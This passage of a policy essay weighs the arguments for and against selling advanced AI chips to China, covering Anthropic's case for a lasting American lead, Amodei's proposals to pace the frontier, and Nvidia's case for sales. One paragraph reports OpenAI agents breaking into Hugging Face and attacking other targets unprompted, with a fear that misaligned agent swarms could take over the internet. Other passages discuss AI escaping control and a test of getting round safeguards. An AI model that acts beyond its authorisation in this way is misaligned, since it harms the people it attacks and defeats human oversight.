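Control over chip supplies could also help deter a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that advanced AI hardware depends on fragile supply chains, which a powerful state could interrupt for months or even years. A government might threaten to do so if a rival began an intelligence recursion, a much milder response than attacking a data centre. A complete ban in peacetime would remove this leverage because there would be no supply left to cut off, while unlimited sales would let the rival build a stockpile and ignore the threat. This gives a supporter of MAIM some reason to prefer limited, conditional sales, although Hendrycks and Khoja do not draw that conclusion.

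Of the bills before Congress in December 2026, the Chip Security Act comes closest to the proposal's plan for compute security, because it would have the government track chips after export. Justifying the proposed ban on Blackwell sales requires the further premise that the world is safer if the United States has a large lead over China.

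## The case for tighter controls to secure an American lead

A large American lead in AI would make the world safer, according to members of both parties in Congress and people at several policy institutes and at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, with fewer exceptions than the rules of December 2026 allow. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that China was making an all-out push to dominate artificial general intelligence, as Fox Business reported in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", according to an article on Senator Jim Banks' website, *US is ‘superhero’,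 China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, Jenkins (2026) argues that export controls exist to protect strategic advantages, even when companies lose sales. At the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

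Most advocates of tighter controls want an American lead for its military and economic advantages. Anthropic shares those reasons and also argues that a country far enough ahead can slow down to make its AI safe without losing its lead.

### Amodei's reply to DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for strong controls earlier that month in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. After R1's release, he argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls mattered more than before.

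Amodei explained his reasoning in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said the cost of producing a model of a given quality had been falling roughly fourfold a year, so a cheap model that matched American ones from six to twelve months earlier was in line with the trend. Developers spend these savings on larger training runs because better models are worth so much. Amodei expected the next stage to require millions of chips, while DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000. He said controls were never going to stop a company from collecting tens of thousands of chips, but a million would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a trade of that size is much harder to hide.

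Amodei's essay described two possible futures. If China obtained millions of chips, both countries would have what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI equivalent to millions of Nobel-level experts working at once. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes him doubting that such a bipolar world would stay balanced. China could direct more talent and money to military uses of AI, and it had the larger industrial base. If China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies would lead at least for a time, and they might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes Amodei calling well-enforced export controls "the most important determinant" of which future arrived. He added that he did not want to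 deny China access to AI as such, according to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*.

### Why advocates concentrate on compute

A country needs electricity, skilled researchers, data and compute to develop frontier AI. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, compared China and the United States on most of these in his written statement to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it trains far more scientists and engineers. Its manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's. It lags badly only in compute, so Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor"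 that could let China close the gap.

"Controllable" matters as much as "significant" here because Washington cannot limit China's electricity supply or mathematical training, but it can restrict chips. A few companies in allied countries make nearly all the advanced chips and the machines used to produce them. According to a former official in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the officials who designed the 2022 controls expected models to keep improving as developers added computing power, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. If that held, a shortage of chips would hurt China more every year.

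Some of the best evidence that the chip shortage hurts Chinese AI companies comes from their own executives. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* cites DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. In May 2025 a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the most severe problem. These executives had little to gain by telling Washington that its policy worked, although companies everywhere complain about chip shortages.

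Critics reply that scarcity will push Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, answers that better methods multiply the value of compute but do not replace it. A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency benefits more if it has ten times the chips. Finding such methods also takes many experiments, which need chips.

Another objection is that China will learn to make its own chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China probably would catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the decisive period to fall between 2026 and 2030. On this view, controls that only delay China are enough if the delay covers those years. The argument therefore depends as much on a forecast of AI progress as on a forecast of Chinese chip production. If the most important advances come in the late 2030s, the United States may have used its leverage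 early and given China a reason to build a rival industry.

Chhabra regards chipmaking equipment as a more durable source of leverage than finished chips. Buyers can stockpile or smuggle chips, but a factory needs a full set of machines, along with spare parts and regular servicing from the companies that built them.

### How a compute lead could compound

Anthropic expects a lead in compute to grow into a lead in methods. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find improvements sooner. As AI models take over more of the research, extra chips also let a laboratory run more of these models as researchers. Anthropic argues that better models will then help build their successors, widening the lead.

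Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, gives figures for part of this process. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Because research divides imperfectly into parallel tasks, this might make its research only about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. If research speed follows a simple power law, those two numbers fix the exponent *a*:

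1.9 = 3.5^a, so a ≈ 0.5

Speed then rises with roughly the square root of compute, so doubling speed takes about four times as many chips. Even so, an American laboratory that started six months ahead would be about 17 months ahead a year later, measured by the time its rival would need to catch up, if the rival copied nothing.

Chinese laboratories have stayed much closer than that. In May 2026, after three and a half years of controls, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". It says the lead is not larger because Chinese developers smuggle in American chips or use them remotely in foreign data centres, and because they practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If Anthropic is right, stopping these practices would let the lead grow. But the lead could also be small because compute matters less than Anthropic thinks, and its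 size alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Caution and bargaining power

Amodei argues that a lead over China would give the United States time to make AI safer. When American legislators propose safety rules for AI, opponents answer that China will overtake the United States if it slows down. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei called that answer "absolutely correct" if the two countries are evenly matched, because each has to worry both that the other will build something unsafe and that the other will dominate it, so neither can stop. He said a country with a two-year lead could spend six months making its models safe and still be ahead.

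American companies also race one another, but Amodei thought that race was easier to manage because one law can bind them all. No higher authority can impose rules on the United States and China. He thought they could cooperate to some extent and guessed that treaties might make things 10 per cent safer, but he did not expect either government to give up the technology without far stronger evidence of danger.

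Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. According to its May paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation using a common technique for getting round safeguards, a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to want American laboratories to reach dangerous capabilities first, but they do not show that a close race causes carelessness, since the Chinese laboratories may have other reasons for testing less.

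Even a few months' lead in AI gives defenders time to repair software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

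A lead may also help in negotiations. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said during the Beijing summit of May 2026 that China wanted to discuss guardrails for AI because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Anthropic also expects talks on safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. But Bessent had an interest in crediting American strength, and a lead that gets China to negotiate may not persuade it to sign an agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

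### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper centers on two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armed forces.

In the first, Congress and the administration have tightened the controls and acted against distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory releases a model that is as large an advance as Mythos Preview was, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, while Chinese companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. The lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

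In the second scenario, the United States has left the gaps in its controls open or loosened the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for its slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across much of the world. They can spare Chinese-made chips for export because customers in China are using American chips that they have bought under licence, smuggled in or accessed remotely. Chinese military hackers have gained access to more critical infrastructure. The United States gets no security advantage from having developed the technology first.

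Anthropic asks for three sets of measures to reach the first scenario. First, it wants the government to stop smuggling, block Chinese laboratories from using foreign data centres, extend the equipment controls and fund more enforcement. Second, it wants Congress to make clear that unauthorised distillation is illegal and to help American laboratories share information about it. Third, it wants the administration to promote American AI abroad so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems. The remote-access rule of November 2026 met part of the first request.

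Chhabra's earlier testimony was more specific about hardware. He urged the administration not to allow sales of H200-class chips to China, but President Trump announced later that month that Nvidia could sell them. Chhabra also called for comprehensive restrictions on all advanced Chinese chip factories and toolmakers, broader countrywide restrictions on equipment sales, and a cutoff of allied components and servicing to Chinese factories. The original MATCH Act was closer to that request than the softened version before Congress in December.

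Anthropic offers the two scenarios as illustrations and gives no probabilities. In both, the outcome depends largely on American policy. Neither covers the possibility that the United States tightens every control and China keeps up anyway, or that the United States gets its lead and then loses control of its own AI.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

Amodei came to think that export controls would not be enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he listed export controls among early measures meant to keep options open, and called for mandatory testing of frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers deliberately improve their models more slowly.

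Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attacked other targets without being asked to. The damage was small, but he feared that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

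The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
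- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Dario Amodei would accept a slowdown in AI development only as large as the controls allow. He wrote that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over Chinese projects, in a passage that *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes critically. If American companies slow by more than that, he argued, projects tied to the CCP will pull ahead, run the risks that American companies are avoiding, and perhaps give China military dominance. He therefore recommended selling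 China neither chips nor chipmaking equipment, acting against distillation, and strengthening security at American laboratories.

The controls would have to lengthen the American lead considerably to allow a slowdown of a year or two. The present lead of several months is too short, while the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's first scenario would be just about enough. Smaller measures fit within the present lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to develop the next one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

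In the second essay, Amodei wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while still "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed a new US-China hotline for AI incidents. He called an AI pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A week later he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

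Other supporters of pacing disagree about how much the size of the American lead limits a slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. Parrack thinks the United States should count its compute advantage, about nine times China's total, as well as its research lead of a few months. American companies could use twice as much compute for research as their Chinese rivals and devote much of the rest to safety and security. This makes a slowdown more feasible than Amodei's rule implies, but it also depends even more on the export controls, and Parrack lists their possible failure as one of the main objections.

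Lifland concludes that if making superintelligence safe takes many years, no plausible American lead will be long enough, and the United States will need an agreement with China even if the controls work well.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from the policy it recommends. It competes with Chinese labs, and Amodei described DeepSeek as a new competitor in the same ChinaTalk interview in which he called for a ban on the H20. Tighter controls would leave those competitors with fewer chips, action against distillation would protect Anthropic's investment in its models, and promoting American AI abroad would bring it customers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, had just reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai have also examined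 the commercial interests behind its policy positions.

Anthropic has given up some revenue for the same cause. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned from China or other restricted regions, wherever they operate. Chhabra presented this to the Senate as putting national security ahead of near-term profit, though the loss may have been small compared with the value of holding back a rival.

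Anthropic's financial interest does not make the argument wrong, and people with no shares in the company make much of the same argument. The interest matters most where outsiders have to take Anthropic's word, for example on how much Chinese laboratories gain from distilling its models. It is also a reason to check which parts of the programme would burden Anthropic. The chip controls burden it little, but outside evaluators and a binding speed limit could be a heavy burden.

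### Does seeking dominance undermine safety?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning in his writing on safety that AI may escape human control, while assuming in his writing on China that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. If AI is as hard to control as Amodei fears, an American lead may only mean that the disaster starts in America. A race for dominance would also bring that disaster closer, and Beijing might see the growing gap as a reason to act before it was too late.

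Amodei's best reply is that a country can stay ahead by speeding up, which leaves less time for caution, or by holding its rival back, which leaves more. He told ChinaTalk that export controls therefore ease the trade-off between leading and being careful. On this view, someone who fears losing control of AI should prefer chip controls to almost any other way of competing, since refusing to sell a chip does not make an American model more dangerous. His argument also does not depend on AI being obedient. He fears what the CCP would do with obedient AI, and if AI is not obedient, he would rather the developers who reach the danger first have time to respond.

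The reply shows that the two aims are compatible, but not that anyone will use the lead for safety. American laboratories stayed ahead as AI development accelerated, and they used their lead largely to compete with one another. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being the leading company "also accelerates the field". Only a law or a binding agreement among American companies would ensure that a lead over China gives them time for safety work, so the case for controls is much stronger as part of his pacing plan than on its own.

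Another limit is that each month of a lead that developers spend on caution leaves one month less for deterring or bargaining with China. Amodei's 2025 example used six months of a two-year lead, leaving eighteen months. The extra year or two he wanted in 2026 would use up half or all of a lead that size, unless a large advantage in compute kept rebuilding it.

Bauschard's other complaint, that advocates rarely say what the lead is in, is harder to answer. A country may have the best model while its rival has better drones or more AI working in factories. Anthropic distinguishes model quality from adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience, and it concedes that China could win on adoption with weaker models. But its figure of 12 to 24 months applies only to model quality, and nobody has shown how many months' lead in models would give a country a decisive military advantage.

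### The disagreement with those who accept parity

Anthropic wants to avoid a world in which the United States and China have AI of similar strength. Hendrycks and his co-authors can accept that outcome because their strategy relies on deterrence.

The disagreement is partly about how AI affects national power. Amodei expects that if both countries had equally capable models, China would be stronger because it could combine them with a larger industrial base. Chhabra told the Senate that China has more than 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity. If both countries can use AI to design weapons but only one can build them quickly, the other needs better AI just to keep the overall balance. A supporter of parity can reply that both countries have nuclear weapons, which make a surplus of ships less decisive. That is true only as long as AI does not undermine nuclear deterrence.

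The two camps also expect restraint to come from different sources. Under mutual deterrence, a government holds back because its rival might attack its data centres. Anthropic wants restraint to come from American law and company commitments, with China too far behind for that restraint to endanger the American lead. This requires trust in the United States, which Anthropic justifies by pointing to the country's democratic institutions. Chinese leaders have no reason to find that reassuring, and democratic institutions do not guarantee that a government with overwhelming power will use it well.

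Whether the goal is an American lead or mutual deterrence affects how American laboratories should protect their models. Those who want a lead need security that can stop the Chinese state. Otherwise, Parrack warns, China could erase much of the lead overnight by stealing model weights. Delaney argued that supporters of mutual deterrence have reason to accept weaker security.

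## The case for selling chips to China

Most opponents of strict chip controls also want the United States to lead in AI. They think a ban on sales would weaken that lead over time, because Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would take the market American companies left. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of this view. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called AI a "five-layer cake", with energy at the bottom and chips, models and applications above it, and said America had to win every layer. He complained that the controls made the chip industry give up a market for the benefit of one company, apparently meaning Anthropic.

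Almost nobody who favors selling chips to China proposes unrestricted sales. Huang told Patel that American customers should get the best chips first, and the most of them. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said he would not sell China the "latest and greatest", according to The Daily Wire's *Trump Admin Faces Critical AI Decision*. ITIF wants a "small yard, high fence" policy that would ban sales to buyers that threaten national security and make Chinese companies wait perhaps 6 or 12 months before ordering a new chip. Blackwell chips reached American customers around the start of 2025, so Chinese companies would already be able to order them even under a 12-month wait.

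Nvidia would profit from these sales even if every national-security argument for them were wrong. It wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory after the government restricted its China sales in April 2025, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before President Trump allowed H200 sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also faces questions about his interests. The New York Times has linked his family's firm to a Malaysian data centre that may serve China's Tencent, according to Stanciuc's *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (2026).

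### The H200 arrangement and what followed

When Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, he said it would support jobs, strengthen American manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, as DW reported. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a more strategic reason in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

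The terms are meant to limit China to chips that American customers do not need. Besides the volume cap and customer screening, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires sellers to show that no American order will be delayed. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before they are shipped to China. The H200s therefore travel from Taiwan to China through America, where they incur a 25 per cent import duty that Trump proclaimed on 14 January, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Sellers cannot avoid this route, because BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments from other countries.

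In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that by 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and equivalents to Chinese-linked companies, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. According to PBS News, the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as having ties to the Chinese military. ITIF's proposal is looser than the administration's policy about which chips China may have, but it would ban sales to companies on the Pentagon's list, so it would have stopped at least these 272,000 chips.

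Far fewer chips arrived than BIS had approved. In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). At the speeds given earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would take almost ten months on 10,000 H200s, and little more than three days on all the chips BIS had approved, if one company could wire them together.

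Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending on 25 October and had no plans to ship more. She gave no reason. If those sales had included all of the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the average price would have been only $4,000, far below that of an H200. Either Nvidia had not counted most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the estimate is too high.

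### Keeping China dependent on American technology

Lutnick made the dependence argument most bluntly in July 2025, when the administration allowed sales of the weaker H20 chip to resume. He wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Rabello's *Lutnick* (2025).

This dependence comes mainly from CUDA, the software programmers use to run their work on Nvidia's chips. Developers spend years learning CUDA and tuning programs for it, and those programs run worse on other hardware until somebody adapts them. Huang says half the world's AI developers are in China. He fears that companies such as DeepSeek will design their open-weight models for Huawei's chips first. Buyers in Africa or the Middle East who wanted to run those models would then get the best performance from Huawei hardware, and Nvidia would lose customers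 well beyond China. Huang called this "a horrible outcome for our nation".

Patel objected that American laboratories already move between chips. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Huang replied that moving them takes a lot of work. That work is a serious obstacle for a small company that wants a model to run without adjustment, but a much smaller one for a laboratory with hundreds of engineers. The frontier developers that matter most to American security are therefore likely to be the least dependent on American chips. The Chinese company Zhipu has already trained a model on domestic chips. A guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* predicted that once Huawei's chips catch up, companies supposedly addicted to American chips will switch in days or weeks.

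Even if Chinese companies stay dependent on American chips, Washington may not gain much leverage. Nvidia can earn money from a dependent customer without threatening anyone, but a government gains influence only if it can credibly threaten to cut off supply and the buyer has no good substitute. Beijing has worked to avoid that position. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have told laboratories to run their models on Chinese chips, while considering H200s for advanced research and development. This lets China use American chips where they help most and keeps a market for Huawei. A later American cutoff could delay new training runs but would not disable the chips China already had.

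Talking openly about addiction also made the policy harder to carry out. Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting, and Beijing told technology companies to halt H20 orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a narrower way to keep China dependent. The United States would sell only chips slightly better than the best China can make in commercial quantities, and would try to hold China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's. Chinese companies would have some reason to keep buying but would gain little capability from each chip. The H200 is probably too powerful to qualify. Patel put the performance of Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half of the H200's.

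Washington could also partly address Huang's worry about other countries without selling chips to China. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recommends that the US finance data centres and training abroad, so that strategically important countries adopt American AI, while keeping the controls on China. This funding may not be enough if Chinese open-weight models become the world's standard and run best on Chinese chips. But the H200 sales would not have prevented that either, because Beijing wanted companies to save Chinese chips for running models, which is also what foreign customers would mostly use chips for.

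### Whether denial speeds Chinese self-reliance

Huang told Patel that the controls had "accelerated their chip industry". Before the controls, a Chinese company that needed AI chips would normally have bought Nvidia's, which were better and easier to program. Once it could no longer buy them, it had to turn to Huawei or another local supplier, which gained money and experience for its next design. In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to Fortune (2025). He also pointed to Huawei's record year and to the Chinese chip companies that had gone public.

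Before the H200 decision, Sacks argued that Huawei would like Washington to ban all American chips from China, and that the United States should therefore "take share away from Huawei with a less current chip". ITIF accepts that China will not depend on American chips forever, but thinks competition can slow Chinese companies by keeping them from reaching the scale they need to lower their costs.

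Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, replies that Beijing identified its reliance on foreign chips as a weakness more than a decade ago and has spent tens of billions of dollars on reducing it. Washington has restricted supplies before and could do so again at any time, so Beijing will keep spending even if Nvidia is allowed to sell. On this view, Huang's argument works better as a criticism of the 2022 controls, which may well have made Chinese companies more willing to buy local chips, than as a case for selling in 2026.

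American competition also takes little business from Chinese factories while they can sell everything they make. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, but Bresnick cites reports that the company would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The self-reliance argument will matter more once Chinese factories can make enough chips to need more customers, and stricter controls on chipmaking equipment would delay that.

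*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* points out that Huang's case also contains a tension. He says China already has enough computing power that American sales would not change what it can do, but also that those sales will decide whether its developers stay with Nvidia. Huang replied to Patel that people without a better choice "take the only choice you have". Both claims could be true if Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips for convenience but can build dangerous models without them, by using more energy and larger numbers of worse chips. But that would require that compute is not a serious bottleneck, and the prices of H200 servers and the complaints of Chinese executives suggest that it is.

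### What lost revenue costs American companies

A chip company has to pay for most of its research before it sells anything, so it can spend more on the next design if it expects a larger market. ITIF argues that access to China would therefore help American chipmakers stay ahead, while exclusion would help their Chinese rivals grow. It also wants the government to stop taking a percentage of export revenue, because it thinks the government should raise money through ordinary taxes rather than one-off deals with companies that need its approval. The 25 per cent duty on the H200 also weakens ITIF's argument, because it takes some of the revenue that would pay for research.

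A ban costs Nvidia less revenue if it can sell the same production elsewhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* that Nvidia could. Chinese companies had placed $16 billion of orders for the H20, which uses many of the same components and factories as the Blackwell chips that American buyers wanted. In a shortage, refusing a Chinese order frees capacity for an American one, so Nvidia loses little. The January 2026 rule reflects this point by requiring that sales to China delay no American order. If officials enforced that condition strictly, they would approve very few sales during a shortage, and sales to China would add more to Nvidia's revenue only when demand elsewhere was weak.

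Nvidia's recent history supports the critics so far. The company removed China from its financial forecasts in June 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts*), but ten months later Huang told Patel that its market share was growing. The revenue argument would be stronger if AI spending outside China fell sharply, because Nvidia would have spare capacity and a greater need for Chinese customers.

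Chipmakers can also earn a good deal in China without selling H200s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. If Nvidia filled those orders at that price, it would earn almost fifteen times as much as it did from its licensed chips in the August-to-October quarter. These cards also add to China's computing power, but the orders weaken the claim that controls on better chips shut Nvidia out of the market altogether.

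### How much depends on an approaching breakthrough

The other three arguments are about who will lead the chip industry over many years. Strict controls are meant to gain time over the next few years, so their value depends partly on how soon AI will become decisive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) makes this question of timing the main reason for loosening them. It considers whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or reach a plateau, a question raised earlier by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. If superintelligence is achievable, Feldman and Sullivan wanted the tightest controls that officials could enforce.

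Brookings judged that AI had reached a plateau. It said scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and described the leading language models as commodities that customers could hardly tell apart. It expected future gains to come from useful applications, and noted that Zhipu had matched some American coding abilities with a model built on Chinese chips. If progress is slow and rivals can copy it, delaying China by a year or two gives the United States no lasting advantage, while American chipmakers may lose the Chinese market permanently.

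Brookings can no longer support looser controls by pointing to stalled AI progress. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, and by September AI was advancing fast enough for Amodei to propose a slowdown. Brookings could still argue that fast progress does not guarantee a decisive advantage for whoever is first, especially if Chinese laboratories remain only months behind.

It also asks too much of the other side. Let *p* be the chance that the decisive advances come before China can make enough chips of its own, *B* the benefit of having delayed China in that case, and *C* the long-run cost of giving up the market. If the controls bring no benefit otherwise, they are worth having when

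pB > C

If the lost market is a fifth as important as the delay, strict controls are worthwhile when *p*, the probability of a breakthrough in the next few years, exceeds 20 per cent. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is unlikely in that time could therefore still reasonably support strict controls, provided that they would delay China.

Chips also have military uses that require no breakthrough. Bresnick describes a Georgetown study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which include requests for coordinated drone swarms and AI systems to help commanders make decisions, and which repeatedly mention DeepSeek's models. Bresnick says some military tasks, particularly recognising objects in images, do not need advanced chips, so strict controls would only partly hinder the Chinese armed forces.

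Huang addressed the short-term danger in less detail than the chip market. When Patel asked how building models on American hardware would stop China from using them for cyberattacks, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way". He proposed talks with China and its researchers about unacceptable uses, and wanted America to stay ahead by building more computing power.

### Chips as something to trade

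A government could also believe that the controls work and still relax them in exchange for something it wants more. Sacks suggested this before the H200 decision, after China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and many electronic products. As long as America needed such goods, he said, "we are going to have to reciprocate in some way". Trump allowed H200 sales after trade negotiations with Beijing, though ITIF complained that the administration had never made clear whether it wanted concessions, revenue or a stronger chip industry.

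These aims call for different behaviour. An official who wants Chinese developers to depend on Nvidia should promise reliable supplies, while a negotiator needs to keep the option of stopping them. A trade of chips for rare earths is also hard to enforce fairly, because Beijing can suspend its rare-earth exports again but Washington cannot take back H200s that Chinese companies have installed. Washington could reduce this risk by releasing chips in small batches as China kept its side of the agreement.

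The H200 was also a weak concession because Chinese companies wanted it more than their government did. Beijing restricted imports of the chip, and by mid-January 2026 Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" it, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Bresnick thinks the administration may be giving up a long-term technological advantage for a brief period of better relations.

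Chatham House, a think tank in London, opposes both bargaining with chips and relying on withholding them from China. Its paper *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argues that the Biden and Trump administrations both overestimated how long chips would remain a chokepoint. Smugglers evade the controls, developers find ways to get more from each chip, and countries gain from AI by using it widely as well as by building the best model. Repeated changes in American policy also make it hard for the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to plan.

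The last objection applies directly to bargaining, because allies have less reason to turn away Chinese customers if Washington may trade away its own restrictions. The claim that chips are a temporary chokepoint is a weaker objection to bargaining, because if America is going to lose its leverage, it has a reason to use that leverage soon, provided that China offers something worthwhile.

Chatham House proposes combining limits on the compute available for training with controls on who can use advanced models and checks on customers who rent computing power. Controls on access to American models would do little about a Chinese laboratory that runs its own model on its own chips, so the proposal still depends on limiting compute in that case.

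Congress could ban the sale of some of the most advanced chips to China. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that a legal limit would let a president tell Xi Jinping that the White House could not lift it, which might make Beijing less likely to use rare earths as pressure. The president also could not offer those chips in return for a concession on AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the existing restrictions were sufficient, but the AI Overwatch Act would prevent the administration from approving sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

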